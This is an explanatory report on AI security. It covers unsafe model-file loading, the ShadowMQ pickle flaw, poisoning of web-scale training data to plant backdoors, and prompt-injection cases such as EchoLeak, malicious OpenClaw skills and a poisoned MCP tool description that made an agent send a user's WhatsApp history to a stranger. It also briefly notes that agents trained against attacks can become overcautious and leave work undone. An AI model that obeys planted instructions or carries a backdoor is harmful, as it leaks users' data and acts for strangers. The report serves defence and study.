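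Fixes also take a long time to reach users. After Keras 3.9 was released with important security fixes, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer versions. Some of those downloads probably came from automated systems reinstalling the version they had always used, but those systems lack the fixes too.

The researchers surveyed practitioners, including 53 who had shared or loaded models. On a scale from 1 to 10, these 53 participants' average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on. The number who worried about arbitrary code execution fell from 44 to 8, and half of those 8 were security specialists. Of the 44 participants who weren't security specialists, 40 saw no such danger with safe mode on.

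Some of that extra comfort was justified, because safe mode reduces the risk. PyTorch's equivalent setting, "weights_only", raised comfort by less, from 5.9 to 7.0. The researchers suggest its more neutral name may be one reason. But the two settings also work differently. PyTorch's requires the user to supply the model's code separately, which participants may have disliked. Measuring the effect of the word "safe" would require showing people the same setting under two names.

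Labels on a hub can mislead people in the same way. Of the 53 participants, 39 said they would feel more comfortable with a model from a hub that runs scanners. Several weeks after the six flaws became public, the researchers uploaded a test file for each one, with Hugging Face's permission. The hub labeled two of the files "Safe" even though none of the scanners supported their format, so none had found a problem.

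### ShadowMQ and the spread of copied code

Pickle can be dangerous even when nobody opens a file. A program that spreads a large model over several processors has to pass Python objects between them, and Pickle is convenient for this. (Ray's machines exchange data in much the same way.) If outsiders can reach the connection, an attacker can send a malicious message and the program will unpickle it immediately.

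In 2024 Oligo Security, which reported the ShadowRay attacks on Ray, found this problem in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications with its Llama models. Llama Stack used ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs. ZeroMQ's Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. The function is fine on a closed network, but Llama Stack accepted network messages without authentication, so anyone who could reach the server could run code on it.

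Oligo's researchers then looked at other programs that run models for users and found nearly the same code in five of them. They named the pattern ShadowMQ. The table shows each project's status in November 2025, when the researchers published their findings.

| Project | Developer | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Replaced Pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | Open-source project | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
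| TensorRT-LLM | Nvidia | Added a check on who sent each message |
| Max Server | Modular | Replaced Pickle with a data-only format |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Made incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft | No fix |

The repairs don't all offer the same protection. Meta and Modular removed the ability to send instructions, so it no longer matters much who sends a message. Nvidia kept Pickle but made the program reject messages from anyone without a secret key, which works as long as nobody steals the key. Oligo counts the vLLM flaw as fixed, while The Hacker News lists it as "not fixed" but addressed. Both descriptions are fair, because the old engine still had the flaw but was no longer the default.

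Some developers had copied the flaw from one another. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers had borrowed from both projects. The evidence for copying is weaker elsewhere. Oligo found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack before it found the others, but doesn't show that the other developers copied Meta's code, although The Hacker News calls the Llama Stack flaw the root cause. Nvidia's programmers, for example, could have chosen the same convenient function independently. Oligo also suggests that AI coding tools may spread such flaws by repeating common examples, but gives no cases.

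Copying is normal and useful in open-source work, and someone who wants to run models quickly has good reason to start from an existing fast program. But the copied file doesn't come with the original programmer's assumptions about who can reach the connection, and it doesn't receive later repairs. When vLLM's developers changed their default engine, SGLang's copy stayed the same until its own maintainers addressed it. The problem was harder to notice because the public CVE entry for vLLM lists only vLLM, and SGLang's version of the flaw had no entry.

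Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to servers running models for real users. ZeroMQ has many uses, so this doesn't show how many of the servers would unpickle a stranger's message. Oligo demonstrated the attack on Nvidia's and Modular's software but didn't report any criminals using the attack.

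## Why can strangers tamper with data gathered from the open web?

Language models are trained on billions of web pages, and image models on billions of captioned pictures. Anyone who can post a comment, edit an encyclopedia or buy a web address can change a little of that material. A developer can therefore train a model on an attacker's material even after refusing every Pickle file and keeping every server behind a firewall.

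### Lists of addresses and snapshots

Research datasets used to contain thousands of carefully chosen examples. The largest now have billions, far too many to check by hand. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers accepted lower-quality data partly because random mistakes do little harm to models. A few mistakes chosen by an attacker are much more harmful.

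Many image datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, gives the addresses of five billion images with a caption for each. It leaves out the images, which would fill several hundred terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems. Researchers who want to train on the images have to download each one from whoever owns its address at the time, and they can't tell from the list whether an image has changed since the list was compiled.

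Text datasets often start from a snapshot, a copy of a source at one moment. Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month, and Common Crawl publishes snapshots of a large part of the web. Everyone who downloads a snapshot gets the same text, but that text includes any malicious edit that was on a page when it was copied, even if an editor removed the edit ten minutes later.

### What poisoning can do

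Attackers who poison training data may want to make the whole model worse, for instance by feeding it nonsense. They may instead plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a hidden trigger, such as an unusual phrase or the yellow square on the stop sign. Or they may want to change what the model says about one subject, such as a company or a war, to everyone who asks.

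A damaged model does badly on ordinary tests, and anyone who asks about the right subject can notice a slanted answer, but a backdoor can stay hidden as long as nobody uses the trigger.

### Expired addresses and short-lived edits

Carlini and colleagues found two weaknesses in the way people collected this data. The first affects datasets that are lists of web addresses for images. People rent web addresses, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the address and replace every image the dataset lists there. The researchers estimated that someone could have gained control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day of its release, 0.1 percent of its images were already on expired addresses that cost less than $1,000 in total.

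Researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, to test whether so small a change could affect a model. A model trained on that copy misidentified a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. The researchers also bought a few expired web domains that had hosted images for each of ten datasets, and recorded who requested the missing images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner of the domains could have poisoned.

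The second weakness affects snapshots. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot process copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, before editors could undo the change. Carlini and colleagues estimated that bad edits could have reached 6.5 percent of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they accept that Wikipedia's limits on editing would probably keep the real figure well below that.

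The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six now include a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the image that changes if the image changes at all. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool and suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order or hold each snapshot back for a day. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes.

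### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

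Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size.

The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion tokens the smallest model trained on. The table compares this share with the largest model's.

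| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a 0.0035% share | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Documents needed for a 0.1% share | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

The same 250 documents were enough to poison the larger model, even though it was trained on about 22 times as much data as the smaller one, so a developer can't rely on clean data to dilute the poison. A larger dataset may even help the attacker, because it draws on more pages where someone could place a document.

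Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the dilution. To test this, the researchers trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data, and the number of poisoned documents still determined the result. The same was true when they fine-tuned (trained further) an existing model with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

The study has important limits. The backdoor only made models produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor.

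Anthropic acknowledges that publishing such results might encourage attackers, but argues that they help defenders more. An attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the data, and someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make it longer. Defenders also have the advantage of acting after the attacker has committed to an attack, but only if they inspect their data.

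### Does the number or the share matter?

Later work supports the finding that planting a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a backdoor in an AI agent through fine-tuning, using different amounts of poisoned and clean data. The number of poisoned examples again decided whether the attack worked, although near the threshold results varied by chance between runs. The clean examples kept the backdoor hidden, and with too few of them the agent misbehaved even without the trigger.

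Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted backdoors in three models by training them from scratch on partly poisoned data. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. When an agent encountered the backdoor's trigger, it could run a command of the attacker's choice. With 0.1 percent of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, did this at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of test prompts. The smallest did so on 13.1 percent.

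That attack needed far more than 250 documents. A 0.1 percent share of the training data was roughly 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut this to 2,500, the success rate of a trigger that was already less effective fell from 20 percent to 1.4 percent. The 1.4 percent figure comes from a single training run, and all three models saw the same amount of data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their share of the data.

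For other aims, the share seems to matter more. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, fine-tuned models to favour a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. Two thousand poisoned examples among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model became at predicting clean text when part of its training data was corrupt. The damage roughly followed

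Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where Δ is the relative increase in the model's error measure, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

One possible explanation is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it does nothing to correct what the model has learned about it. But clean text contains plenty of grammar, and plenty about Catholicism. (This is a guess from the pattern of results, which come from quite different experiments.)

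### From a web comment to a trained model

Most of these experiments put poisoned documents directly into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many poisoned documents would reach the data if an attacker posted them as comments on other people's websites. They simulated the comments on stored copies of pages and posted nothing.

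About 3.4 percent of the pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the comments planted on those pages, and 5.5 percent of the pages that still contained one passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying these rates gives the share of all pages that would carry a planted comment into the final dataset, about 0.13 percent. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate uses one openly published set of filters, and large companies' filters may be stricter.

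Text planted in training data doesn't always have a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. This raised the largest model's preference for the attacker's choice by 19 percentage points. That model had 1.3 billion parameters, and after it was trained on clean data to act as an assistant, less than 3 points of the increase remained. The smallest model kept more of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoors were strongest in their largest model.

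Results for backdoors conflict as well. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on human preferences disabled a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests. Hu and colleagues trained on preferences from the same collection, but their backdoor survived almost unchanged. The preferences concern harmful conversation, so they may correct a model that gives harmful answers without affecting one that runs a bad command.

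### Propaganda written for machines

The best-known attempt to influence AI systems through the open web is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual model, puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some of the sites have few readers, and The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) says the network almost certainly intends to shape what particular language models say.

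DFRLab, which investigates online influence campaigns, found the network's articles in Common Crawl and also found signs that models had learned from them. This is probably the strongest public evidence of deliberate poisoning outside a laboratory. But an article in Common Crawl must still pass each developer's filters, and its presence there doesn't show how much it changed any model.

Studies of chatbots' answers are harder to interpret because many chatbots search the web before they reply. In 2025 the company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from the network, and about a third of the answers repeated them. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) cites a later audit that found limited evidence of deliberate manipulation and attributed such answers mainly to a shortage of other sources.

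Two recent studies suggest that live search is also vulnerable. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. In 34.6 percent of Russian-language answers, the assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 4.0 percent of Latvian-language answers. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of answers. The questions concerned contested topics with little mainstream coverage, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

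Hobbyists try to poison models too. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers, and a case in which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A model can pick up a false claim when summarising search results, without any change to its training. The developer can correct this by excluding the site from searches, whereas correcting a false claim in the training data may require new training.

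### Why confirmed cases are rare

Sceptics can point out that after years of warnings, nobody has publicly shown that a stranger's web page planted a working backdoor in a widely used model. This makes economic sense, because stealing a password is usually easier. To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to wait months for a model to train, can't easily tell whether the documents got in, and then needs a way to profit from the trigger.

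People usually argue that a successful backdoor would be very hard to notice. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned models that did as well on ordinary tests as the clean ones (58.5 against 58.3 percent for the largest model). Companies also rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it.

How reassuring the silence is depends on how likely a search would be to find something. Suppose that a model is as likely as not to have a backdoor, and that a search finds nothing. If the search would catch 90 percent of backdoors, the probability falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If it would catch only 10 percent, the probability falls to just 47 percent. (All these numbers are invented.)

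Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for web addresses that had changed owner and now showed different pictures. They found one, whose new owner was displaying advertisements, and nothing malicious. This is decent evidence that nobody had tampered with those datasets this way by 2022, but it doesn't cover text or later datasets.

People would probably notice damaged models and slanted answers, so the lack of confirmed cases is more reassuring about those than about backdoors. As sceptics point out, the experiments show what an attacker could do, not how often anyone does it.

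### Hashes, provenance records and filters

A hash reliably shows that an image has changed since it was listed in a dataset, but not whether the change was malicious. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. Rejecting every mismatch would have discarded 62 percent of the images still online. Looser hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can fool them.

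Hashes also don't protect a dataset if the page was already malicious when the people compiling the dataset first saw it, or if nobody checks the hashes. Two older face datasets had hashes for years, but most of the popular download programs didn't check them.

Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and, ideally, who could have changed it. A developer can use them to leave out known bad sources, as TildeOpen's developers did with the Pravda network. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page and giving less weight to sites where anyone can post without an account. This would block many strangers with little effort, though it would lose some useful discussion.

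A trusted source can carry an attacker's material. An expired domain keeps its good reputation after a stranger buys it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources, so a developer who blocks every Pravda site may still collect some of the network's claims from Wikipedia.

Filters examine the content itself. Developers can make them strict, because losing one good page in a hundred hardly matters when there are billions. But a strict filter can still fail, because an attacker needs so few bad pages. If 250 documents are enough and 10,000 reach the filter, a filter that catches 97 percent of them still lets 300 through. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for captioned images that suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test set-ups, but the paper lists attackers who adapt to the filter and false alarms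 on clean data as important limits.

Draganov and colleagues give the strongest evidence against relying on filters alone. Their poisoned examples looked like short, ordinary answers, and the attack still worked after each of 11 defences was applied to the data. In one defence, a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked removed suspicious examples, and in another, a model reworded every answer. However, in the main experiments the attacker had written every answer in the fine-tuning data, which is far more control than a stranger gets by posting on the web. The attack is more relevant to a developer who buys or downloads a ready-made dataset.

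Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where the data came from with checks on whole datasets and on the finished model. Questioning the trained models sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but it worked less well when they showed the preference only after being given a secret password.

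## Why do language models follow instructions hidden in what they read?

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its reading material in the same form. It is much quicker than poisoning training data, because the attacker only has to get a finished model to read some text. Someone who poisons training data has to wait months and may never find out whether it worked.

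### One sequence of text

When someone uses an AI assistant, the software around the model joins the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents the task needs into a single input for the model. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes this input as "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens". The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until it has written a reply.

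Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a pancake recipe. The page's author has used white text on a white background to ask any AI system that reads the page to end its reply with a joke about ducks. The model receives the developer's rule to be brief and helpful, followed by the user's request, the recipe, and the hidden request for a joke. In its training data, people who asked for a joke often got one, and later training rewarded the model for doing what people asked. The reply is therefore fairly likely to end with a duck joke, although the user never wanted one.

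Developers mark where each part of the input sequence begins and train models to give a document less authority than the user. But the marks are also tokens in that sequence. They make a model less likely to follow instructions hidden in a document without ruling it out, whereas a password check rejects a wrong password every time.

This did little harm while people typed their own prompts. A user might talk a chatbot into an answer its developer didn't want, but the conversation contained no text from strangers. Then developers connected models to email, web browsers and company files, and let them take actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for the recipient's agent to forward a month of internal messages. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instructions and may follow them, and an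 attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

The design, like the trusted host lists of the 1980s, stayed much the same while its surroundings changed. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. Check Point, a security company cited in SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), detected about five times as much indirect prompt injection in May 2026 as in March, reaching nearly 1 percent of the prompts it observed. Some detections may be failed attempts or false alarms, so the increase doesn't show how many attacks worked.

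### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's email and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could use it to steal a company's confidential data by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the flaw, CVE-2025-32711.

The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot followed the stranger's instructions, and confidential details left the company as Copilot's answer appeared on the screen. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

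Copilot had several safeguards, including a filter trained to recognise prompt injection, and the researchers got past all of them. The damage also depended on the decision to let Copilot read whatever the employee could read. Because Copilot put a stranger's email into the same sequence as the company's own files, a stranger with no account at the company could in effect use the employee's access.

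Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published their findings on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, so vulnerable old versions did not stay in use as they have with Ray and Keras. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from an AI system in commercial use. That is a little strong, since Microsoft found no evidence that anyone other than the researchers had used the flaw.

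The repair closed one route for data to leave the company, but Copilot's model still reads everything as one sequence. Microsoft reportedly also added options to exclude outside emails from some of Copilot's work. This protects more generally, but an assistant that ignores outside email will sometimes miss the message the user is asking about.

### OpenClaw

Microsoft had a security team and a filter, but OpenClaw began as one developer's project. It is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and acts through their accounts. According to ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw Security Crisis Deepens* (2026), it reached 12 million downloads in about three months, along with 368,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers use stars to bookmark projects. Neither figure is a count of users, because people can star a project without running it or download it several times.

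OpenClaw users soon put their installations on the public internet. Censys's count of exposed installations rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, according to the security company Adversa AI. Adversa AI also notes that OpenClaw kept users' passwords and access keys in plain text, so an intruder could read them.

Later counts of exposed installations disagree. ClawSpiral gives 135,000 in May 2026, while CyberDesserts' *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) reports that an analysis of Censys data in March found 63,070. The lower figure seems safer to use, because ClawSpiral gives the same 135,000 for exposed installations and for those without a login, which would mean that hardly any exposed user had turned on a login.

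Users can extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills from a public registry called ClawHub. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill there. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills between 27 January and 1 February. Many posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media accounts. Underhill's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (2026) reports that the security company Koi soon counted 341, of which 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign.

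CyberDesserts later put the total at 1,184, or about one in twelve, in a registry that had grown past 13,700 skills. ClawSpiral gives 820 for May, or a fifth of the registry. That implies a registry of about 4,100 skills, so its figures probably date from earlier in the year.

Most of this evidence about OpenClaw concerns problems older than prompt injection, although people often cite OpenClaw as an example of prompt injection. The exposed installations resemble exposed Ray clusters, and the malicious skills resemble malicious model files on a public hub. ThaiCERT describes skills whose documentation persuaded users to install harmful software, which didn't require fooling the model. But prompt injection makes the same design more dangerous, because an agent that holds someone's passwords and reads messages from strangers can do harm even if its owner installs nothing malicious and doesn't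 expose the agent to the internet.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to calendars, databases and other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared set of rules that lets a developer write one connection for a tool and use it with many models. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server.

The first version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 5 November 2024, had no framework for authorization, which means deciding what a program may do on a user's behalf. Somebody who runs a tool on their own computer for their own use hardly needs one, but a company that offers a tool to thousands of customers does. The protocol's developers added a "comprehensive authorization framework" on 26 March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In June they revised the protocol again to stop a malicious server from obtaining an access token (a temporary digital key)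 meant for a different server (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

That was quick compared with Ray, whose developers took years to add a login. But authorization only controls who may use a tool and doesn't affect the text a tool gives the model. Every MCP server describes its tools in words, and the model reads those descriptions to decide which tool to use and how.

Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated the problem in April 2025, the month after authorization was introduced. According to SmarterArticles, a user connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp tool and to one that supplied a random fact each day. The second tool's owner later changed its description to include instructions about WhatsApp. The agent followed them and sent the user's message history to a stranger through the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved.

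The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) stops a server's list of tools from varying between connections. This should make it harder for the server's owner to show one user a harmless list and another a malicious one, but it wouldn't by itself stop the owner from changing a tool's description for everyone.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't work here

Programmers have seen a similar problem before, called SQL injection. SQL is a language programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and a careless programmer builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can then change what the database does. Attackers have used this to copy or alter entire databases.

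A parameterised query prevents this. The website sends the database a complete command with a blank where the name should go, and sends the name separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so nothing in the name can become part of the command. The protection doesn't depend on recognising malicious names.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned security staff not to expect a similar fix for prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text asking the model to approve it for interview. As in SQL injection, data becomes an instruction. A parameterised query can enforce the distinction a database makes between commands and data, but a language model makes no such distinction because it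 processes every token in the same way.

David C therefore thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever remove prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries remove SQL injection. He compares the model to a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises assuming that some attacks will succeed, limiting what they can achieve, and avoiding language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

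OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Six months later, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, called it an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

The NCSC's argument is very strong against any promise of guaranteed protection. It is weaker as a forecast of how often attacks will succeed, because a model could in principle ignore the line about ducks 999,999 times in a million without an enforced boundary between instructions and data. People are also inherently confusable, and banks employ them despite that risk. David C also limits the argument to current models, and a different kind of model might keep instructions and data apart from the start.

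Even so, SQL injection is a discouraging precedent. The attacks peaked around 2010, though researchers had described them in the 1990s. Although the flaw had a complete fix, it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made the attacks rare.

### Training models to resist

Test results suggest that models are rapidly getting better at resisting hidden instructions. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in web browsers, because no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. On a broader benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, matched or improved on Fable 5 in each of Anthropic's tests.

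No successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but it is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2 percent. The Gray Swan benchmark uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that people wrote against particular models in contests. Anthropic notes that the models in those contests typically do worse on the benchmark because many of the attacks were tailored to them. Newer models face attacks that were designed for other models.

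Contests with live attackers are harder to pass. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the model do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer. About 3 percent of attempts succeeded overall. Attacks worked against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

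More capable models were only slightly more resistant, so developers can't expect general progress to solve the problem. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several companies' models, which fits the NCSC's view that the cause is common to all of them. The attackers had unusual advantages, since they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of what happens to real users. All 13 models are now at least a generation old.

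Models learn to resist hidden instructions partly by training on examples of attacks, and the choice of examples matters more than their number. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports an experiment in which researchers at three universities used two automated attack tools on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three new kinds of attack. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the other copy.

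A difference of eight tasks could be partly luck, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated the same few tricks in different words. A model that has seen one trick thousands of times may learn to recognise that trick and little else.

Training can also make agents too cautious. An agent that stops whenever a document looks suspicious is safe from the attack but leaves the user's work undone, and a stranger can halt it by sending it such a document. The universities' own method, PIPETTE, collects more varied attacks and trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for testing agents, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time against agents trained this way. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250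 times still succeeded on up to 10 percent of 40 tasks chosen for being easy to attack.

There is decent evidence that PIPETTE did not make the agent much less useful. When there was no attack, the trained version of Qwen3-4B completed 63 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks (64.95 percent), compared with 60 (61.86 percent) for the original. This difference is too small to show that training made the agent better.

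The results of testing a defence depend on how hard the testers try to break it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences in their original tests, but all 12 failed against attackers who adapted to them. A defence's success against old attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop a new attacker who knows what the defence is.

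### Filters

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that looks for injected instructions. Some filters check text before the main model acts on it, and others check the action the model is about to take. Anthropic uses both in some of its products and points out that an attack has to get past each of them to succeed.

Using two filters helps more if they miss different attacks. Suppose each misses one attack in ten. Both will miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but as many as one in ten if they tend to miss the same attacks. A filter that looks at actions should miss somewhat different attacks from one that looks at text, because an attacker can reword a request to forward someone's email, but the agent still has to forward the email for the attack to work.

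The NCSC is particularly sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. EchoLeak showed that a trained filter can fail too. Even a filter that works can remove information the agent needs. In Zorz's example, PromptGuard discards the whole email when it detects an attack. If that email also contained the meeting time the user asked for, the agent can't finish the task.

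Published results usually cover filters and training together. Anthropic's page on prompt injection defenses compares its browser extension for Claude with and without safeguards, using an automated attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* puts the attackers' success rate against the improved version at 1 percent and describes this as a "meaningful risk". If the same rate applied to an email read by a thousand agents, about ten would obey it. Neither this rate nor the earlier ones for Opus 4.6 come with a count of the ordinary tasks the filters disrupted.

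### Limited permissions and human approval

Other defences are meant to limit the damage if the model is fooled. David C recommends that when a model reads something from another person, its permissions should drop to what that person would be allowed to do. The rule came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search the company's files, because the stranger wouldn't be allowed to.

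This rule would have stopped EchoLeak without any improvement in Copilot's model. It would also have stopped Copilot from answering questions that need both an outside email and an internal file, which are much of what people want such an assistant for. Limited permissions have no single success rate, because an attack may still fool the model but achieve less. How many tasks the assistant can no longer do depends on which permissions the developer removes.

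Ordinary restrictions are also fairly coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes an agent that is allowed to send email but can't reach anything else outside the company. An injected instruction can still make it put confidential data in a plausible email, because the restriction covers which tools the agent can use but not what it sends with them.

Asking the user to approve each action is among the most common protections. It works well for rare and obvious decisions, such as a large payment, but less well when an agent takes hundreds of small steps, because a user who has approved fifty harmless ones will probably approve the next without reading it. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user saw what looked like an ordinary message from a tool they had already approved.

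The organisers of the public contest chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's real work, such as marking an important email as read while sorting an inbox, and even a careful person could easily approve these. Users can often review a record of everything the agent did, but Dziemian and colleagues think these records are too long and complicated for people to check effectively. How well human approval works would therefore depend on the users as much as on the software, and the tests of models described above did not include users.

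Developers already let software make some of these decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now defaults to a mode in which a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous. This avoids the problem of bored users but relies on another model that an attacker might fool.

### Separating the plan from the data

The closest equivalent to a parameterised query is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). It leaves the language model unchanged and adds the missing boundary between instructions and data in the software around it.

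Suppose a user asks an agent to send Anna the address in Bob's latest email. CaMeL handles the request in several steps:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds Bob's latest email, extracts an address and sends the address to Anna.
2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each piece of data with where it came from.
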